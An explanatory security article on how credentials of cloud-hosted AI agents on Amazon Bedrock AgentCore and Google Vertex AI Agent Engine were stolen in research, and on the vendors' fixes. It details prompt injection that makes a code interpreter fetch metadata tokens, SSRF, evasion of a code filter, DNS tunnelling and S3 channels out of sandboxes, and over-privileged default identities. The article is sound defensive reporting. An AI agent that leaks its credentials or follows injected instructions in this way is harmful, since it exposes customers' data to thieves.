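# Stolen credentials of cloud-hosted AI agents: the attacks, and revocation, rotation and customer-owned identities as responses

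## How a cloud-hosted agent gets its credentials, and how they can be stolen

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies often run their agents on a cloud platform, where the agent has its own identity, separate from any employee's. It proves that identity with a credential, a string of characters that the platform's other services accept. Someone who copies the string from the agent's environment can use it to read data as the agent. From 2025 onwards, security researchers showed how to do this on Amazon's and Google's agent platforms, and the two companies responded with changed defaults, clearer documentation or new kinds of identity that customers can choose. How far these responses limit the damage depends on how cloud credentials work, and most of those mechanisms predate AI agents.

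### Where the agent runs

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the usual design of AI agents in a May 2025 study of attacks on them. A program sends a task to a large language model, which does the reasoning. When the model's output names a tool, the program calls that tool and sends the result back to the model, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as a database query or a web search. One common tool is a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes.

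For the study, Unit 42 built an investment assistant from three cooperating agents. An orchestration agent talks to the user and assigns tasks to the other two. A news agent can use a search engine and a web page reader. A stock agent can use the portfolio database, a share price feed and a code interpreter for drawing charts.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the managed platform for agents and tools from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs each user session in its own microVM, a small virtual machine that AWS says has its own processor, memory and file system. Google's counterpart is Vertex AI Agent Engine, which documentation of late 2026 calls Agent Runtime. It runs the agent in a container, an isolated package of software, which Google builds during deployment unless the customer supplies one. The language model usually runs elsewhere, and the agent's code calls it over the network. An attacker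 who gets into the microVM or container therefore finds the agent's tools, code and credentials, but usually not the model.

### One legitimate request

Software needs an account just as a person does. Google Cloud calls an application's account a service account. The equivalent on AgentCore is the execution role, a set of permissions that an agent or tool takes on while it runs.

Customers can create service accounts themselves, but Google also creates and manages some, called service agents, so that its services can act in a customer's project (the unit in which a Google customer keeps its resources). Many service agents receive their permissions automatically. They do not appear in the customer's list of service accounts, and Google Cloud notes that the page showing who has access to a project omits them until the reader ticks a box. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* explains that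 an agent on Agent Engine runs under a service agent if the customer chooses nothing else. A customer can therefore easily deploy an agent without ever having looked at the identity it uses.

Suppose the agent has to read a file in Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service. Everyone who can read the agent's code could see a password written into it, so cloud platforms instead provide a metadata service, an address that only software inside the machine can reach. The agent's code sends a request to that address. In Google Cloud's example, the reply contains an access token, its remaining lifetime in seconds (3,599, one second short of an hour) and its type, "Bearer". The code attaches the token to its request for the file. The storage service identifies the service account the token belongs to, checks whether that account may read the file, and returns the contents or an error. Usually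 a software library handles the whole exchange and the developer never sees a token.

The word "bearer" is the important part of that reply. A bearer token gives access to whoever holds it, "regardless of how they obtained the token", in the words of Google Cloud's *Token types*. The storage service checks that the token is genuine and current and that the account has the permission. It does not check that the request comes from the agent. (Google has since introduced tokens that also require proof of a private key, which a thief would not have.)

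A service account's access token expires after an hour by default. A service account key is a private key file that the customer downloads, and it stays valid until someone deletes it, unless the customer has set an expiry time in advance. Google Cloud therefore recommends short-lived credentials. It also stops the holder of a token from using it to create a new token for the same account, since thieves could otherwise "refresh stolen tokens indefinitely". But an attacker whose code is still running inside the machine can get another token from the metadata service, as the agent does.

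### What a token opens

A credential's reach is all the data and actions it gives access to. On Google's platform, this depends on the identity's permissions and the token's OAuth scopes. Permissions, which Google bundles into roles, define what the identity may do. Scopes, which are part of OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, define which services the token can be used with, sometimes with a further limit such as "read only". A request succeeds only if both the permissions and the scopes allow it.

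In Google's example, a service account has an administrator's role over stored files but is attached to a machine whose storage scope is read-only. By default, programs on that machine that use Google's standard tools cannot change files, even though the role permits it. Even a token with the broadest scope allows only what the account's roles permit.

The scope limit partly blocked an attack described in *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026). The two researchers, from the security company XM Cyber, took a service agent's token from a cluster running Ray, a library for spreading AI workloads over many machines. The service agent's role allowed it to issue tokens for service accounts, which could have given the researchers access to further identities. Those operations failed because the token's scope did not include identity management, but the token could still be used to read and write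 stored files and database tables.

Scopes are unreliable protection, however, because Google describes them as a legacy mechanism and they do not apply to every kind of call. Google advises setting the broad scope and restricting access through roles. Protection therefore depends mostly on permissions, which should follow the principle of least privilege, meaning that an identity has only the permissions its task needs.

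AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of an execution role limited to reading and writing files in one named storage bucket. It also advises giving the role no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent have, because otherwise they could gain privileges by invoking it. Both limits are harder to keep when agents share an identity. Several agents on Agent Engine can run under one service account, and any permission granted for one of them is then available to all.

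### The theft in five steps

The demonstrations on Amazon's and Google's platforms differ a good deal in their details, but they follow the same course:

1. The attacker gains influence over what runs, or over what addresses the software requests, inside the agent's environment.
2. The attacker's code or request reads the credential from the metadata service.
3. The credential leaves the environment.
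4. The attacker presents it to cloud services from some other machine.
5. Those services return data that the agent's task never called for.

An attacker who can run code on the agent's machine can read the credential without a further break-in, because the metadata service checks only whether the caller is on the machine. AWS warns customers that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials".

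Getting the credential out can be just as simple, because an attacker who is conversing with the agent can receive the token in its reply. A sandbox without internet access is meant to block the other routes. The attacker could instead use the credential inside the sandbox, but a microVM lasts only as long as its session. A copied token works until it expires, and using it from outside also avoids any limits the sandbox places on network traffic.

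The damage from the last step depends on what the stolen identity can access. With the role from AWS's example, the thief gets the contents of one bucket. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported that a thief using the credentials of Google's default service agent could read every storage bucket in the customer's project.

Most of the remedies limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential and do not prevent the early steps of the attack. Narrow permissions on a service account reduce what the thief can access. Revocation (making a credential stop working before it would expire) and short lifetimes both reduce the time in which the thief can use it. A token bound to a private key is useless to someone who has copied only the token.

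### Ways in

An agent's tools are ordinary code, and whoever writes a tool decides what it does. In *Double Agents*, Unit 42 deployed an agent with a tool that fetched the service agent's credentials each time anyone used the agent. The researchers added the tool themselves, so the experiment does not show how an outsider would plant one. They suggest that developers will import it, since developers share and reuse ready-made agents much as they do other open-source software. Unit 42 has described a similar danger in model files. Attackers upload a file to a public repository, sometimes under official-looking branding, and loading it runs hidden code that can collect Amazon credentials from the metadata service. The model then works normally, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

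A colleague with permission to update an agent can also misuse its identity. Shparaga and Hasson used an account that could update an existing agent on Agent Engine but could not read the project's storage. They updated the agent with code hidden in a currency conversion tool. The next time they or an innocent user called the tool, the code ran under the agent's identity. Developers who may update an agent therefore have, in effect, access to everything it can reach, even if their organization considers the permission modest.

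In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model treats as instructions, which requires no permissions in the cloud project. In Unit 42's test of the investment assistant, the attacker was one of its users. The attacker's message made the orchestration agent pass a task to the stock agent, whose code interpreter then requested the machine's access token from the metadata service. The researchers built the assistant in two open-source frameworks and ran the same attacks against both versions. They attributed most of the weaknesses to the tools and to insecure design and configuration, rather than to the frameworks.

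The injected text can also come from a web page that the agent reads. Unit 42 used this method to extract a user's conversation history but did not try it on credentials. Filters and stricter instructions make such attacks harder, but NCSC, the British government's cyber security centre, points out that they try to separate instructions from data in a technology that does not distinguish between them. Blocking the code interpreter from reaching the metadata service, which is also on Unit 42's list of measures, is a stronger defence. This works for a company running its own containers, but it is less straightforward on AgentCore, because a tool with an execution role gets its credentials through the metadata service in every network mode.

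In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker tricks a server into fetching an address, without running any code inside the environment. Since the request comes from inside the network, it can reach places that the attacker cannot. Security engineers have long treated this as a bug in web applications, but an agent with a web page reader is designed to fetch addresses on request. Unit 42 asked the news agent to read a "news" site that was really a private server on the internal network, and the agent did so without special persuasion. When the address is that of the metadata service, and the service answers plain requests, the returned page contains the credential.

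### The confused deputy

In several of these attacks, a party with weak privileges gets a program with strong privileges to act for it. Such a program is called a confused deputy. The term goes back to a short 1988 paper by the software architect Norm Hardy, and AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines it in much the same way.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given a compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

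Hardy could not blame any one line of code, because the part of the compiler that wrote debugging output had been correct until someone added the licence. He concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using. He proposed giving programs "capabilities", references that both name a file and authorize its use. The user would then give the compiler the right to write to a file along with its name, which a user without that right could not do.

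A hosted agent is in a similar position because it uses one credential to act on its developer's instructions, a user's message and the text of whatever page it has just read. Shparaga and Hasson called their update attack a confused deputy for this reason, and the NCSC has proposed thinking of prompt injection as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy". Assigning blame is again difficult. When the XM Cyber researchers reported their findings, Google replied that the services were working as intended.

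The agent's case is worse than that of Tymshare's compiler because an agent can give its authority away. The compiler misused its licence but never handed it over, so the user had to go back to the compiler for each further misuse. Someone who gets a bearer token from an agent can use it without the agent, and correcting the agent's behaviour afterwards does not invalidate the stolen copy.

### Amazon's change of 2019

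Ordinary cloud servers had the same weakness long before anyone ran agents on them. For about a decade, the metadata service on EC2, Amazon's rented servers, gave out credentials in response to any plain request from the server, including one forged by an outsider. Amazon introduced a second version in 2019, some months after a breach at the bank Capital One that PortSwigger's *‘Belt and suspenders’ protections added to metadata services* connected with a misconfigured web firewall. In the design described in AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, software must first open a session, using a type of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. It receives a session token, a password that works only for the metadata service, and must include it in every later request. The service does not open a session for a request that carries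 the usual mark of a proxy, and by default the session token travels in packets that expire if another machine tries to forward them. AWS judged this design stronger than requiring a fixed header, as Google's metadata service does, because many SSRF flaws also let the attacker add headers. The old version stayed on by default. In November 2023 InfoQ reported that new types of EC2 server would support only the second version, though customers could still switch the first one back on.

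AgentCore arrived in 2025 without that protection. Unit 42 found that the metadata service in its microVMs answered requests without a session token, so a single SSRF flaw in an agent could have exposed the credentials of its execution role. Newly deployed agents have required the token since February 2026. This improves protection against SSRF, but code already running inside the microVM can still open a session, including any code that a code interpreter is given to run.

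## July 2025 to February 2026: credentials readable inside Amazon's code sandbox

AWS released a preview of AgentCore on 16 July 2025. One of its tools, the Code Interpreter, runs code in a microVM separate from the agent. AWS offered it as a safety measure, because an agent that runs whatever code its model writes could otherwise expose data. But if a customer gives the interpreter an execution role, code in the microVM can obtain that role's credentials. Over the following months, researchers at three security companies investigated who could obtain those credentials and how the credentials could leave the sandbox.

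### Borrowing the interpreter's role

A customer can use the interpreter that AWS supplies or create a custom one. The supplied interpreter includes Amazon's command line tool but no credentials, so code running in it can use the customer's other AWS services only if the caller passes in a credential. A custom interpreter can have its own execution role, and the AWS documentation gave the example of code that works with files in Amazon S3, AWS's storage service.

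In Sonrai Security's 2025 article *AWS AgentCore*, the researcher Nigel Sood showed that an attacker can use such an interpreter without going through an agent. A custom interpreter is a separate resource in the customer's account. Any user or program with permissions to start a session and to invoke the interpreter can send it code directly, and the code runs with the interpreter's role. Sood sent ordinary commands to an interpreter that had a role and confirmed that AWS treated them as coming from that role. The attack needs no prompt injection, because no language model is involved.

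Suppose a company has an agent that charts its payroll, and gives the agent's interpreter a role that can read the payroll files. A developer who cannot open those files but is allowed to invoke interpreters can tell this one to read and print them, which makes the interpreter another confused deputy. The company could easily overlook the problem, because people usually check who can use an AWS role by reading its trust policy, which lists who may assume the role. For an interpreter's role, that list must include the AgentCore service, but the developer can use the role without being on the list. A user who is also allowed to create interpreters and assign roles to them can choose a more powerful role than any existing interpreter has.

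Rented servers and other AWS services that run code under a role have long offered the same route to higher privileges, and Sood did not present this as a new type of attack. But AgentCore lacked some of the usual defences. Owners of many sensitive AWS resources can attach a policy to the resource that names who may use it. AgentCore did not support such policies in 2025, and AWS did not log invocations by default. That left service control policies, which apply to a whole organization and which the developer who creates an interpreter usually cannot edit.

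AWS has since filled part of this gap. By April 2026, customers could attach policies to agent runtimes and gateways, according to AWS's *Identity and access management for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which did not list interpreters. In November 2026, AWS announced resource control policies in its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. These policies limit access to AgentCore resources across an organization, including access from outside it.

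### Credentials inside the sandbox

Sood's first article dealt mainly with interpreters in public mode, which have full internet access. AWS also offered a sandbox mode, which it described as "complete isolation with no external network access". Code in a sandboxed interpreter could still use S3, but its calls to most other AWS services failed. A customer might reasonably have concluded that excess permissions did no harm there, because an attacker's code could not use a permission to start new servers, for example, without reaching the service that starts them.

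Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*, Sood's second article of 2025, showed why this was wrong. Sood noticed that the sandbox reached S3 through the same programming interface that any other customer uses. Requests to that interface need a credential, so the microVM had to have one, and its metadata service was the obvious place to look. The only barrier was a filter in AgentCore that rejected submitted code containing certain strings associated with the metadata service. The filter checked the program's text but not what the program did when it ran, so Sood got past it with little effort. The interpreter then returned its role's credentials as ordinary output.

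Sood loaded the credentials on another machine and successfully repeated a request to AWS's identity service that had failed inside the sandbox. In another test, AWS refused a request to list the account's servers until Sood switched to the interpreter's role. The sandbox had blocked the use of these permissions from inside but had not prevented the credentials from being taken and used elsewhere.

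Sood concluded from this that sandboxed interpreters are "no safer than public ones" against people who invoke them directly. The evidence supports that claim, because such a caller receives the program's output in the normal reply and needs no other connection. The evidence does not support the same conclusion for an attacker who can plant code but never sees its output. At this stage of the research, the sandbox was still an obstacle to that attacker.

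AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour, and that customers were responsible for configuring execution roles properly and not giving interpreter sessions excessive privileges. This is partly reasonable, because a program that works with S3 needs a credential, and the interpreter's purpose is to run programs that AWS has not seen before. But the phrase "complete isolation" had given customers a reason to be less careful with roles. AWS published its page on credentials management after Sood's report, and the page's warning about code inside the microVM also applies to the sandbox.

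Sood recommended keeping AWS permissions out of the interpreter where possible. If an agent regularly needs the same data, a developer can write a small function that performs only that operation and let the agent call it through AgentCore's gateway. The function holds the permission, so code in the sandbox has nothing valuable to steal. A customer can also run the interpreter without a role. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* noted in mid-2026 that an interpreter without a role has no credentials to expose.

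### Sending data out through name lookups

An attacker who cannot read the interpreter's output needs another way to get data back. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a spreadsheet that an employee later uploads to the company's chatbot, but only the employee would see the chatbot's answer. If the sandbox really had no outside connection, the planted code could read the credentials but could not send them anywhere.

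The weak point was the domain name system (DNS), which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. To find an address, a computer asks a server called a resolver, which passes the question to the server responsible for that domain. Anyone who owns a domain can run that server and see the lookups that reach it. A program that cannot open a connection to any outside machine can therefore still send data out in the names it looks up and receive instructions in the answers, a technique called DNS tunnelling.

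On 1 September 2025, Kinnaird McQuade of the security company BeyondTrust reported to AWS that code in the sandbox could send domain name lookups to outside servers. McQuade had told a sandboxed interpreter to contact a server that BeyondTrust was monitoring. The connection failed, as it should have, but the lookup got through (BeyondTrust, 2026). AWS reproduced the result within days and asked for a demonstration of two-way communication. On 20 October, BeyondTrust supplied one that gave its operator an interactive command line inside the sandbox.

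The demonstration began with a spreadsheet that contained hidden instructions. When the model read the file as part of its prompt, it wrote a program for the interpreter that included the attacker's code. The code polled for commands and returned the results through DNS lookups. The attacker used it to list the storage buckets visible to the interpreter's role, and copied out customer records, access keys and revenue figures that BeyondTrust had invented for the test.

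The researchers set up both the role and the bucket, so the test shows what an attacker could do with a permissive role but not whether customers' roles were permissive. The tunnel itself added no permissions. BeyondTrust gave reasons to expect broad roles in practice, among them a very permissive default in AWS's starter toolkit. It also noted that the same role can serve an agent runtime, a gateway and an interpreter, because the role's trust policy identifies all three as the same AWS service. A developer can easily reuse a gateway's role, which may need to read stored passwords, for an interpreter that doesn't need them.

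Besides using prompt injection, an attacker could get such code into the sandbox by compromising one of the more than 270 third-party software packages that come with the interpreter. BeyondTrust warned that a compromised package could open the same channel as soon as a program loaded it.

AWS deployed a fix on 1 November 2025, but on 17 November it told BeyondTrust that it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors" and was working on a sturdier one. On 23 December it said that it would not fix the behaviour and would change the description of sandbox mode instead. A week later it rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for security flaws, and rewarded McQuade with a $100 gift card for AWS merchandise.

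When BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, AWS responded that its services were "operating as expected" and thanked McQuade for a report that had led it to clarify the documentation. AWS said the sandbox gave network access only to S3 and resolved names so that S3 would work. That explains why the sandbox looked up the names of S3's own servers, but not why it also looked up other names, which AWS later blocked while keeping S3 available.

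### The same channel, found again

Unit 42 found the channel independently and reported it on 17 November 2025, the day AWS told BeyondTrust about the withdrawn fix. Its researchers started from the metadata service, where they found an undocumented web address for uploading files to an AWS-owned S3 bucket. AWS confirmed that its own software used the address to store logs and that the address allowed writing only to one narrow location. Because a machine must look up S3's name to upload files there, the researchers tested whether the sandbox would also resolve an unrelated public name, and it did.

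They then had the interpreter look up a name under their own domain that contained a placeholder for secret data, and their server received the lookup. Unit 42's published test was smaller than BeyondTrust's because it sent out a few characters rather than a working credential. But the team had already read the role's credentials inside the same sandbox, and those are longer strings that could be sent the same way.

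Unit 42 also argued that the word "sandbox" made the risk worse, because customers who trusted it often attached powerful roles they would never have given to an interpreter in public mode. This is plausible, but Unit 42 did not report how many customers did so.

### Why a missing token mattered for agents

In the same research, Unit 42 found that the metadata service did not require a session token, which affected the agent runtime and the Code Interpreter very differently.

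The agent runtime hosts the program that the customer wrote. Outsiders may be able to talk to the agent, but they are not supposed to be able to run code there. They could still exploit server-side request forgery, a common kind of web flaw. If the flaw lets them choose only the address of a request, they cannot use it to obtain a session token, so requiring the token can prevent the flaw from exposing a credential.

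The token does almost nothing to protect the interpreter, because an attacker there already writes the program and can have it request a token. Unit 42 therefore did not count the missing token as a vulnerability in the interpreter. BeyondTrust's mid-2026 research confirmed that the token adds little protection by reading the role's credentials from an interpreter that used the token-based version.

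AWS changed the defaults on 14 February 2026, but the change did not cover everything:

- In accounts that had never used AgentCore's runtime, browser or interpreter, all new agents and tools accept only requests with a token.
- In accounts that had used them before, newly deployed agents accept only requests with a token.
- The browser and the interpreter otherwise support both versions by default.
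- For agents deployed earlier, AWS provided a setting, described in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*, with which the customer can require the token.

An agent deployed in autumn 2025 may therefore still answer plain metadata requests unless someone has changed the setting or redeployed it. The old version could also matter more for the browser than for the interpreter. Both can have an execution role, but the browser also opens addresses on request.

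### What the sandbox allows now

In the documentation it rewrote after these reports, AWS said that sandboxed code could use S3 "and perform DNS resolution". AWS told customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer controls within AWS. To stop DNS tunnelling in that mode, AWS recommended a filter called Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall.

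AWS eventually fixed the sandbox too. BeyondTrust dates the change to 15 April 2026, a month after it published its findings. Eleven days later, the cloud engineer Mariusz Gebala tested all three network modes in Amazon's Frankfurt region. Gebala (2026) reported in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that a sandboxed interpreter could no longer look up outside domain names. It could look up AWS service names but connect only to S3. The metadata service rejected a plain request but still issued tokens.

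Gebala supposed that his results differed from Unit 42's either because AWS had tightened the sandbox before Unit 42 published on 7 April, or because Unit 42 had described public mode under an older name. BeyondTrust's dates give a simpler explanation: AWS made the change eight days after Unit 42's article. Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, a follow-up by Sood later in 2026, also found that outside names no longer resolved. Because two independent tests match BeyondTrust's account, there is little doubt that AWS has closed the DNS channel in sandbox mode.

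AWS has changed its description of the sandbox accordingly. *Resource management* now describes "limited external network access to AWS services", names S3 as the service that sandboxed code can use, and no longer mentions DNS. But AWS's release notes for February and April 2026 list neither the new metadata defaults nor the DNS fix, so a customer who relied on the notes would have missed both.

Closing the DNS channel did not isolate the sandbox. In his follow-up, Sood found that sandboxed code could reach any S3 bucket, including other organizations' buckets. The interpreter could read and write files in a public bucket without using an execution role. For a private bucket, the attacker could supply a presigned URL, a link that carries temporary authorization. Sood and McQuade extended BeyondTrust's demonstration tool to pass commands and results through files in such a bucket. They again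 obtained an interactive command line inside the sandbox, starting from a malicious file and a web application vulnerable to prompt injection.

Sood did not call this a vulnerability, because access to S3 is a documented feature. AWS cannot know which buckets a customer's programs need, and a new restriction could break working programs. But planted code can still read the role's credentials from the metadata service and has a way to send them out, much as it did before April.

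Gebala foresaw this kind of attack but did not test it. He thought it would work only if the interpreter's role had permission to write to the attacker's bucket, and concluded that the defence was to narrow the role's permissions rather than rely on network controls. Sood's results contradict this, because the attack needs no permission from the role if it uses a public bucket or a presigned URL. A narrow role still limits what a stolen credential can access, but it does not prevent the attack.

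VPC mode can close the DNS channel, but does not do so by default. Gebala connected an interpreter to a private network with no route to the internet. Connections to outside machines failed, as he expected, but lookups of outside names succeeded, because the resolver AWS provides in such networks looks up any name. His test showed that the path was open, but he did not send data through it. When he added the DNS filter and set it to allow only Amazon's own names, the outside lookups failed. So at the end of April 2026, VPC mode without the filter was more open to DNS tunnelling than the simpler sandbox.

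S3 needs a separate restriction. If the interpreter has to use S3 from a VPC, Sood advises sending the traffic through a gateway endpoint (a private connection from the customer's network to S3) whose policy allows only the buckets the program needs.

The differences between the modes come down to the following, leaving aside the short-lived fix of November 2025:

| Network mode | Can it look up outside names? | What can it connect to? |
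|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Any internet address |
| Sandbox, until 15 April 2026 | Yes | Amazon S3 |
| Sandbox, since 15 April 2026 | No | Amazon S3, including other organizations' buckets |
| VPC without a DNS filter | Yes | Whatever the customer's network allows |
| VPC with a DNS filter | Only names the customer permits | Whatever the customer's network allows |

Since January 2026, companies have been able to write policies that require interpreters to run in VPC mode on approved networks. AWS also offers an automated compliance check (*bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*) that flags custom interpreters using public or sandbox mode. The check covers only the mode, so an interpreter in a VPC with no DNS filter and no restriction on S3 would pass.

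## January to March 2026: Google's default service agent opened a whole project's storage

On AgentCore, customers chose the role that a custom interpreter ran with, and an interpreter without a role had no credentials to steal. On Google's Agent Engine, if a customer chose no identity for an agent, Google supplied a default one, called a service agent, that already had permissions. Two research teams extracted this service agent's token and showed how much a thief could read with it. XM Cyber, which published its findings on 15 January 2026, investigated how someone with few permissions could get the token. Unit 42, which published in March, used it to explore the customer's project and then Google's own.

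### Three kinds of project

A managed service such as Agent Engine involves three kinds of Google Cloud project:

- The consumer project belongs to the customer and holds the company's own files and databases.
- The producer project belongs to the provider of the service, in this case Google. Google Cloud's *Getting Started with the Service Consumer Management API* defines it as the project that hosts the managed service.
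- A tenant project also belongs to the provider, but it contains resources "dedicated to a single service consumer", in the words of Google Cloud's *Managing Tenant Projects*. Agents on Agent Engine run in tenant projects.

Suppose a retailer deploys an agent that answers questions about orders. The order files are in the retailer's consumer project. Google builds the agent's container from software in the producer project, and the container runs in a tenant project, which Google manages.

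The agent therefore runs outside the project that holds its data and needs a credential to access that project. Someone who steals the credential can also access the project, as far as the credential's permissions allow.

### What the default identity could do

The default identity was the Reasoning Engine Service Agent ("reasoning engine" is the name for a deployed agent in Google's programming interface). Each project has one, so all agents in a project that keep the default share it. According to the permissions that Shparaga and Hasson listed, it could:

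- list the project's storage buckets and the files in them, and read those files
- read and update sessions, which are records of users' conversations with agents, and add events to them
- read, create, change and delete memories, which are facts that agents keep from one conversation to the next
- see basic information about the project, and write log entries and monitoring data

The list includes permission to read stored files, but not to change or delete them. Many agents need to read files, but here the permission applied to the whole project. Google Cloud's *Service agents* notes that this service agent receives its role on the project, and a role granted at that level covers all the project's resources of the relevant kind. An agent that only converted currencies could therefore read a company's payroll files if both were in the same project. It could not read files in a separate project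 unless someone had granted it access.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns customers that ready-made roles "often contain more permissions than you need" and recommends custom roles that contain only the necessary ones. Yet when Google creates the platform's service agents, it gives each one a ready-made role.

Customers could also give the default identity more permissions. In mid-2025, Google Cloud's set-up page explained how to grant the service agent further roles if an agent needed them, and mentioned no other identity that an agent could use. Each added role increased what an attacker could access with a stolen token.

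The permission to change memories may be just as dangerous as the read access both teams emphasized. Agents use their memories in later conversations, so a thief could in principle plant false information or instructions that an agent might act on long after the stolen token had expired. Neither team reported trying this.

### From updating an agent to reading the project's files

In XM Cyber's scenario, the attacker already has an account in the customer's project, perhaps as an employee or by stealing an employee's password. The attack relies on the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's framework for building agents, which accepts any Python code as a tool. Shparaga and Hasson hid code in the currency conversion tool to open a remote command line on the machine running the agent, then used that command line to obtain the service agent's token.

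The researchers then reduced the account's permissions to see how few the attack required. In a usual deployment, the developer's software packages the agent's code and uploads it to a storage bucket called a staging bucket, from which Agent Engine collects it. On its set-up page of mid-2025, Google told developers to get a storage administrator role for this. A company could reasonably have concluded that nobody could change an agent's code without storage permissions.

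That conclusion would have been wrong, because Shparaga and Hasson found that Agent Engine also accepted a public bucket belonging to any other account. An attacker could put the code in a bucket outside the company for Agent Engine to collect. The attack then required permission to update agents (aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update) but no storage permission in the victim's project.

According to Google Cloud, the administrator role for its AI platform gives full control over agents, sessions and memories but includes no permissions for Cloud Storage. An attacker with only this role could still have read every file in the project by updating an agent that ran under the default identity. An attacker with permission to update agents but not to read their conversations would also have gained access to those conversations.

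The attack requires an existing agent that uses the default identity, and an account that can update that agent. It therefore lets an insider, or someone who has taken over an insider's account, gain more access, but it doesn't give an outsider a way into the project.

### From a read-only role to root access

In XM Cyber's second finding, on clusters running the Ray library, the attacker started with less access. Google automatically attached a different identity, the Custom Code Service Agent, to each cluster's head node, the machine that coordinates the others.

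The Vertex AI Viewer role is meant for people who only need to look at resources, and it lets them list Ray clusters and see their details. Shparaga and Hasson found that Google's web console showed these users a link labelled "Head node interactive shell". The link opened a command line on the head node with root access, which gives unrestricted control of the machine. The user could then request the service agent's token from the metadata service.

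An attacker could do more damage to stored data with this token than with the one from Agent Engine, because it allowed writing as well as reading. A user with a read-only role could therefore change the company's data. The attack was possible only in projects with a Ray cluster.

The Ray finding is also harder to defend as a design choice. Anyone who can update an agent can change the code it runs, so a careful administrator might expect that permission to include the agent's own access. Few administrators would expect a role called Viewer to include a root command line, so they may have given the role to many people.

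### An agent that returned its own credentials

Unit 42 also used the ADK, but it deployed a new agent instead of altering an existing one. When the researchers called the new agent, its reply contained the access token, the token's scopes, the name of the service agent the token belonged to, and the name of the project in which the new agent was running.

The researchers first used the token to read the storage buckets in the consumer project. Unit 42 and XM Cyber listed the same four storage permissions, and Google's documentation of the role included them, so there is little doubt about what the token could access.

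How an attacker would obtain the token is less certain, because Unit 42's researchers deployed the malicious agent themselves. An attacker might use prompt injection to steal the token from a benign agent if one of the agent's tools could reach the metadata service, but neither team demonstrated this on Agent Engine. Neither team reported that criminals had stolen a token.

### Access to Google's own projects

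The token also gave access to private Google repositories of container images, the stored templates from which containers start. Unit 42 found the name of one such repository in the logs while deploying its agent. Attempts with ordinary customer identities failed, which shows that the repositories were not public. With the service agent's token, the researchers downloaded several images from them.

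According to Unit 42, the images formed the core of Google's system for running agents. The token also let the researchers list the repositories' other contents, including many restricted images they had not known about. They warned that an attacker could search the software for weaknesses and use the list to work out how Google builds its services. Unit 42 did not report finding customer data in the images, so the risk to customers was indirect.

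The researchers deployed their own agent, which makes little difference to this finding because any customer can deploy one in its own project. Presumably any customer could therefore have obtained such a token and downloaded the same images without attacking another company.

Unit 42 did not explain why a customer's agent had access to Google's images, but Google Cloud's documentation suggests a reason. According to the documentation, the default service agent imports container images that customers supply. If the same service agent also fetched Google's images during deployment, it needed permission to download them. It would then have kept that permission while serving as the identity of the customer's running code. Like Hardy's compiler, the service agent would have had a permission granted for a different purpose.

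The researchers then used the token to open the storage buckets in the tenant project. They found the agent's deployment files, which included a list of required software packages and the instructions for building the container. The instructions named internal Google projects and buckets. The buckets also held the agent's code in a Python pickle file, and when the researchers unpacked it in a contained environment, they found more of Google's own source code. The deployment files belonged to their own agent, and the researchers did not report reaching another customer's tenant project.

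Loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it, as Python's documentation warns. Unit 42 argued that an attacker who altered this file could install a lasting backdoor in the agent, but it did not test this or report that the token could write to the bucket. XM Cyber had shown that anyone with permission to update the agent could replace its code through the normal deployment process, which is easier than altering the pickle file.

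### What stayed closed

Unit 42 could use the token to list and download restricted images, but failed to open a restricted storage bucket named in the build instructions. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* therefore overstated the access when it described "unrestricted access" to the Google project that hosts Vertex AI.

A thief who could alter the images might have done far more harm, because Google uses them to build other customers' agents. Unit 42 raised this possibility with Google's security team. Google answered that the service agent could not alter production images and that nobody could override the controls preventing it. Unit 42 accepted this answer but did not describe testing it, so the evidence on this point comes mainly from Google.

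The token's scopes were much broader than its permissions. They included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow them. But the default identity had no permissions in Google Workspace, the office software that includes these services, so a thief could not use the token to read a company's mail or documents unless someone had given the service agent access.

Unit 42 called the missing permissions an effective boundary but criticized the scopes as a structural weakness. The Ray case supports that criticism, because a narrow scope had stopped the researchers from using permissions that the service agent had. On Agent Engine, the missing permissions were the only barrier between the token and Workspace, and customers can grant such permissions for ordinary reasons. For example, Google Cloud tells customers to share a Google Sheets file with another of the platform's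 service agents if that agent needs to read it. If a company shared a file with its agents' default identity in the same way, a stolen token could presumably open that file.

### How Google responded

Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team to decide whether they needed a fix. ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026) instead described the findings as a high-severity vulnerability and attributed it to insecure default configurations. Shparaga and Hasson advised customers to restrict the permission to update agents, review who could view Ray clusters, and use Agent Engine's threat detection feature for monitoring.

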